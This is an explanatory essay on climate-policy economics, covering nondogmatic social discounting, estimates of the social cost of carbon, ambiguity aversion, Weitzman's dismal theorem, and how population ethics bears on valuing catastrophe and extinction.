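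The planners agree on the discount rate but still disagree on the value of a distant benefit. With p at 0.975, the patient planner in this example values welfare in the far future about 2.1 times as highly as the impatient one does. That gap is much smaller than the one between dogmatic planners, who differ by a factor of 62 at 100 years and by more at every later date.

Disagreement about η disappears in a different way. In a growing economy, the long-run rate depends on the lowest η on the list of plausible views. With growth at 2%, a planner whose η is 2 would normally add 4 percentage points to δ, but if the list includes an η of 0.05, every planner ends up adding only 0.1. One unusual view can therefore set the growth term for everyone, so it matters a great deal who decides which views are plausible.

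For the published calibration, Millner treated the 173 complete survey answers as the views of dogmatic planners, then let each planner switch to any of the other views with equal probability. Even one change of view in 40 years greatly narrows the range of recommended discount rates at medium and long distances. The paper's online appendix, *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting*, traces most of the early narrowing to the growth term. Beyond about 50 years, nearly all the remaining disagreement is about δ.

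### Is a possible change of view a reason?

An earlier draft, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, uses much the same mathematics but justifies it differently. Its experts give weight to other opinions because they don't want to impose their own on people who will disagree with them. In the published paper, the weight reflects the chance that planners will change their minds. This answers critics who ask why an expert should defer to other experts, but it raises the harder question of why planners should defer to views they might hold later.

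Suppose a planner with a δ of 0.1% expects to switch once in 40 years to the view with a factor of 0.95, and a planner who holds that view may switch back at the same rate. Their shared long-run δ is 1.6%. The value the first planner puts on welfare a century from now falls from 90% of the value of welfare today to about 25%. If the planner thinks that discounting future people is a moral error, they may well ask why the chance of making that error later is a reason to give it weight now. Someone who expects to become selfish in old age has a reason to limit their future choices, but no reason to start being selfish early.

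People change their views for good reasons as well as bad ones. If the planner would change their mind only after hearing a better argument, some deference to their later view makes sense. The model includes only the probability of a change of mind, so it can't distinguish persuasion from corruption. It also doesn't describe someone who is simply unsure which view is correct. A planner who permanently gave each of the two original views a 50% chance of being right would average the discount factors and get a long-run δ of 1%. The nondogmatic planner with the same even weights gets 3%, because they expect to keep changing their mind every year.

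### The social cost of carbon

Current emissions cause warming for more than a century, so agreement about distant years should bring estimates of the social cost of carbon closer together. Jaakkola and Millner (*Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, 2022) tested this in a modified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They sorted the survey answers into ten groups and put a planner from each group in charge of policy in turn. In the version of the theory they used, planners look directly only one period ahead. This keeps plans time consistent even when views change, because each planner wants their successor to do well by the successor's own standards.

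Dogmatic planners put the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide at $3 to $459. If they allow for a change of view once in 40 years, the range shrinks by a factor of 4.6, to $27–126. If they allow for a change every ten years, it shrinks to $46–96.

Much of the narrowing comes from the group at the top, with a δ of 0.4% and an η of 0.4. Jaakkola and Millner point out that neither value is extreme and that this is the fourth-largest of the ten groups. They also repeat the comparison on the narrowest range that covers 90% of the sample and find a 7.7-fold reduction, but the starting range still includes the top group's $459 estimate, so that check doesn't remove its influence. Convergence isn't guaranteed, because two planners with different values of δ and η may happen to agree on the cost of carbon, and a little open-mindedness can then make their estimates differ.

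### Low rates are not zero rates

Millner and Heal conclude in their review that long-run discount rates should probably be very low, because averaging, Feng and Ke's approach and nondogmatic planning all lower at least one of δ and η to the panel's lowest value or below. δ matters more for longtermism, and the three approaches agree less about it. Averaging lowers δ to the panel's lowest value, and Feng and Ke's planner usually chooses a value below that. Nondogmatic planners generally settle on a mixture, which may be well above the lowest value.

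Under equal-weight averaging of 1%, 2% and 6%, a unit of welfare in 1,000 years counts for about 1/63,000 of a unit today. If the most patient expert favored 0.1% instead of 1%, it would count for about an eighth. Over such a long period, the method of combining views matters less than whether the panel includes anyone who hardly discounts at all, and how much weight that person gets.

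## Ambiguity and catastrophe in climate policy

Experts disagree about facts as well as about δ and η. For example, scientists have published many incompatible probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Economists call uncertainty about which probability distribution is right *ambiguity*. An ambiguity-averse planner prefers a gamble with known odds to one with disputed odds, even if the disputed odds average out to the same figure.

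Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, ask how much this attitude adds to the case for cutting emissions. They take 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity. Any weights used to average these into one would be largely a matter of judgement, because the studies share data and have already used the historical temperature record, which therefore can't show which of them is best. After averaging, nobody could tell the judgement from the evidence.

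### A rule for disputed odds

Millner and colleagues use a rule that the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005. The planner works out the expected utility of a policy under each distribution, and then combines the results:

V = w₁h(EU₁) + w₂h(EU₂) + …

Here EU₁ is expected utility under the first distribution, w₁ is the planner's weight on that distribution, and h is an increasing, concave function. Because h is concave, a loss of expected utility under one distribution matters more than an equal gain under another with the same weight. If h were a straight line, the rule would be the same as averaging the distributions. For η above 1, Millner and colleagues set h(U) = −(−U)^(1+ξ)/(1+ξ), where a higher ξ means more aversion to ambiguity.

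Suppose future consumption will be 100 if warming is moderate and 50 if it is severe. The chance of severe warming is 5% under one climate model and 35% under another, and the planner trusts both models equally. Strict emission cuts would guarantee consumption of 82. With η = 2, utility can be written as −100/c, so expected utility without the cuts is −1.05 under the first model and −1.35 under the second.

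| How the planner values the future without cuts | Equivalent certain consumption |
|---|---|
| Average consumption only | 90.0 |
| With risk aversion (η = 2, ξ = 0) | 83.3 |
| With ambiguity aversion as well (η = 2, ξ = 10) | 78.5 |

The planner with ξ = 0 rejects the cuts, because 83.3 is more than 82, and the planner with ξ = 10 accepts them. When the second planner considers a small change to the no-cuts policy, the pessimistic model has an effective weight of about 93% instead of 50%.

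Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) point out in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, an earlier version of the paper, that ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour cutting emissions. It favours whatever narrows the gap between the models. Cuts do this in the example, but if the models disagreed about the cost of the cuts, an ambiguity-averse planner might cut less. They think disagreement about the climate matters more than disagreement about the cost of cuts, because even very expensive cuts would cost far less than extreme warming.

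### Twenty distributions in one climate model

To measure the effect, they put the 20 distributions into DICE with equal weights. They compared business as usual with a path designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial concentration. They measured welfare by the constant level of consumption that would be as good as each path.

The results depend heavily on the assumed damage from high warming. In the standard version of DICE, warming of 2.5°C reduces output by 1.7% and warming of 5°C reduces it by 6.5%. With these figures, ambiguity aversion makes almost no difference. Martin Weitzman proposed a damage function with the same loss at 2.5°C but a 25% loss at 5°C. Under that function, with δ = 0.1% and η = 2, the gain from cutting emissions rises from about 20% at ξ = 0 to about 45% at ξ = 10. Earlier work had used laboratory experiments to infer a plausible range of 5 to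 10 for ξ, so the 45% figure assumes a value at the top of that range.

A formula that other economists had derived for a simpler case helps to explain this:

social discount rate = δ + ημ − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²) − ½ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, where μ is average expected growth. The variance of growth within each model is σ², and the variance of average growth between models is σ₀². The last term rises with the square of σ₀. With η = 2 and ξ = 10, it lowers the rate by 0.15 percentage points if σ₀ is 1 percentage point, but by 1.35 points if σ₀ is 3. When damages rise steeply with warming, disagreement about climate sensitivity leads to large disagreement about growth, and so to a large σ₀.

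The cuts were already the better policy at ξ = 0, so ambiguity aversion only increased the gain from them. The size of that increase depends on losses at around 5°C of warming, and Millner and colleagues admit that scientists can do little more than speculate about those losses. They left out ambiguity about damages because they lacked credible distributions for it. They expect that including it would strengthen the case for cuts, which is plausible but untested in their model.

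### Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

The main objection comes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which starts from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is likelier than red and the second implies the opposite. The choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, under which a choice between two bets should not depend on cases where both pay the same. Here, both bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

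Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such choices have absurd consequences once new information is available. Someone with extreme ambiguity aversion judges every bet by its worst possible odds. They choose "red or yellow", which wins two times in three, over "black or yellow", which might win only one time in three. If they could learn before betting whether the ball is yellow, and it wasn't, they would switch to black, because the chance of black would be at least a third and the chance of red might be zero. Accepting the information therefore amounts to betting on "black or yellow", the bet they ranked lower, so they refuse it even though it is free.

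Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person does value information, but also values commitment. If they could bind themselves to "red or yellow", listening would do them no harm. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, defend ambiguity aversion on different grounds. They accept that the sure-thing principle is hard to fault by itself, but argue that together with the other standard axioms it forces people to give a precise probability to everything, however poor the evidence. They call this "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" for decisions about humanity's future that are based on models nobody can validate.

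Siniscalchi's reply works better for individuals than for governments, which usually can't bind their successors. The rule that Millner and colleagues use in DICE avoids the reversal by taking time consistency as an axiom, but they don't test how a planner would treat new research. They consider only two cases, one where all ambiguity disappears after 30 years and one where none ever does. Heal and Millner make a good case for keeping disputed odds separate, but their argument doesn't establish how large ξ should be for a government. If ξ is very large, the most pessimistic distribution determines the policy.

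### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, Weitzman argued that catastrophic risks could outweigh every other consideration in climate policy, even for a planner with no aversion to ambiguity. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) examines this argument, known as the *dismal theorem*, and the replies to it.

If consumption is 1 today and c in the future, the amount worth giving up today for a small, certain unit of future consumption is proportional to the expected marginal utility of c. With the usual power utility, marginal utility is c^(−η). If we write c as e^(−x), marginal utility becomes e^(ηx), and a large x means a catastrophe.

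Even if growth follows a bell curve, nobody knows how wide the curve is, and a finite number of observations can't rule out very wide ones. With Weitzman's prior, averaging over the possible widths gives a fat tail, in which the probability density falls only as a power of x, such as x^(−4). More observations make the density fall faster, but never exponentially. With η = 2, moving from x = 10 to x = 20 multiplies marginal utility by about 485 million and divides the density by only 16. The contributions to expected marginal utility keep growing as x increases, so the expectation is infinite. Discounting doesn't make it finite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

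Critics who question the theorem's relevance to cost-benefit analysis note that it concerns only the first small unit of consumption transferred to the future. Once society has set aside a guaranteed amount, consumption can't fall below that amount, so marginal utility is finite again. When η = 2, a reserve of 1% of today's consumption limits marginal utility to 10,000 times its current level. Millner accepts the mathematics but denies that anyone can make such a transfer. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe but doesn't guarantee any consumption to the people who live through one.

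Millner therefore extends the theorem to policies that only change the odds. Suppose that the density of extreme temperatures falls as T^(−k) and consumption falls as T^(−γ). For η above 1, the loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η−1)), and expected utility is finite only if

k > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If k = 2 (from a simple model of climate sensitivity) and γ = 2 (the DICE value), η has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damages (γ of about 6.7), η has to be below 1.15. Many economists use higher values of η, so Millner finds this criticism unconvincing.

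Other critics reject the fat tails themselves. Weitzman's prior was meant to express complete ignorance, but another standard way to express it gives a thin tail. The climate argument for fat tails starts from feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks, and by 1.2/(1 − f) with feedbacks of strength f. This is 6°C at f = 0.8 and 12°C at f = 0.9, so modest uncertainty about f produces a long tail of very high sensitivities. But the higher the sensitivity, the longer the warming takes. In a simple model that Millner examines, the temperature at any given date has an upper limit, however high the sensitivity.

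Millner concedes that Weitzman's original argument for fat tails isn't robust, but maintains that the theorem doesn't need fat tails. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, any positive probability of reaching that temperature makes expected utility diverge when η is 1 or more. Standard damage functions exclude this only because they are implausible at high temperatures. DICE's, for example, implies that 20°C of warming would reduce output by only about half.

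Millner accepts the criticism aimed at power utility. If any chance of zero consumption, however small, is infinitely bad, the utility function may be at fault. Millner considers a function with marginal utility proportional to (ν + c/η)^(−η), which is finite at zero consumption whenever ν is positive. In an example with η = 4 and a fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. The choice of ν matters much less above 1.

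Millner also cites a proof by Graciela Chichilnisky that, with bounded utility, sufficiently small probabilities can't change the ranking of two policies. How small the probabilities must be depends on how bad the worst outcome is, so the proof doesn't justify ignoring a risk of one in 10,000.

Choosing ν means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, and asking individuals may not settle that. Suppose each person's utility is −(0.1 + c)^(−r), where c is consumption relative to today's level and r varies between people. Let r follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that very high values are rare. Each person's loss is finite even at zero consumption, but average utility is minus infinity once consumption falls below about 27% of today's level, because the most risk-averse people dominate the average. A real population is finite, so the loss would be enormous but not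 infinite. The example still weakens William Nordhaus's argument that low spending on asteroid defence shows how little society would pay to avoid catastrophe.

### Later tests

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for fat tails in three models that the US government has used: DICE, PAGE and FUND. They ran each model 100,000 times with varying parameters and estimated a *tail index* for the social cost of carbon. An index below 1 means the average is infinite, as in the dismal theorem. With δ at 1% and η at 1, the index is about 9 in DICE, 3.5 in PAGE and 0.6 in FUND. The FUND index is about 1.0 if losses in poor regions get no extra weight. With δ at 3%, the index is above 1 in FUND too.

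They also analysed 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon and could not rule out an infinite average. The abstract of the journal version, *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), describes this as "qualified support". The results of these tests reflect modelling choices more than the climate. PAGE, for instance, draws its parameters from distributions with fixed upper limits, which makes a thin tail likely.

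### Catastrophe and lives that never exist

At x = 10, people would live on about 1/22,000 of today's consumption, which is too little for anyone to survive. Millner calls it absurd to let consumption fall to zero while ignoring what happens to the population. Weitzman's formula makes sense only as average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of whoever is alive. By that standard, adding someone whose life is worse than nothing can be an improvement if everyone else is even worse off.

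The main alternative, total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's wellbeing. It leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*: 8 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 are worse than 801 billion with a wellbeing of 0.1. Millner prefers *critical-level utilitarianism*, which the philosopher John Broome has defended. It counts only the amount by which each person's wellbeing exceeds a fixed positive level:

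social welfare = population × (average wellbeing − critical level)

In this example the critical level is 3, zero is the point at which a life is just worth living, and totals are in billions:

| Outcome | Average | Total | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people at 10 | 10 | 80 | 56 |
| 1 billion people at 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Nobody | undefined | 0 | 0 |

This formula makes the dismal theorem less likely to hold, because the population shrinks as consumption approaches zero. With η = 2, social welfare stays finite if the population falls proportionally faster than consumption, and Millner expects it to fall much faster than that. But the formula also ranks extinction above the survival of a billion people whose lives are worth living, which many people will find harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion.

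Méjean and colleagues, in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, follow Millner's call to value population change explicitly. In *When opposites attract*, Méjean compares 250 carbon budgets and interprets a fall in social welfare to zero as human extinction. Assigning zero welfare to extinction is an ethical choice. Power utility with η of 1 or more assigns minus infinity to zero consumption, so modelling extinction as zero consumption would treat people who never exist as if they were starving.

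If extinction is assigned a value of zero, the loss from it is the value of the lives that would have followed. Suppose those people would have had a wellbeing of 10. Total utilitarianism counts all of it, a critical level of 3 leaves 70%, and a critical level of 9 leaves 10%. With a critical level of 11, their absence would be an improvement. A better estimate of the probability of extinction would change how much weight this loss or gain gets in a decision, but it can't determine which critical level is right.
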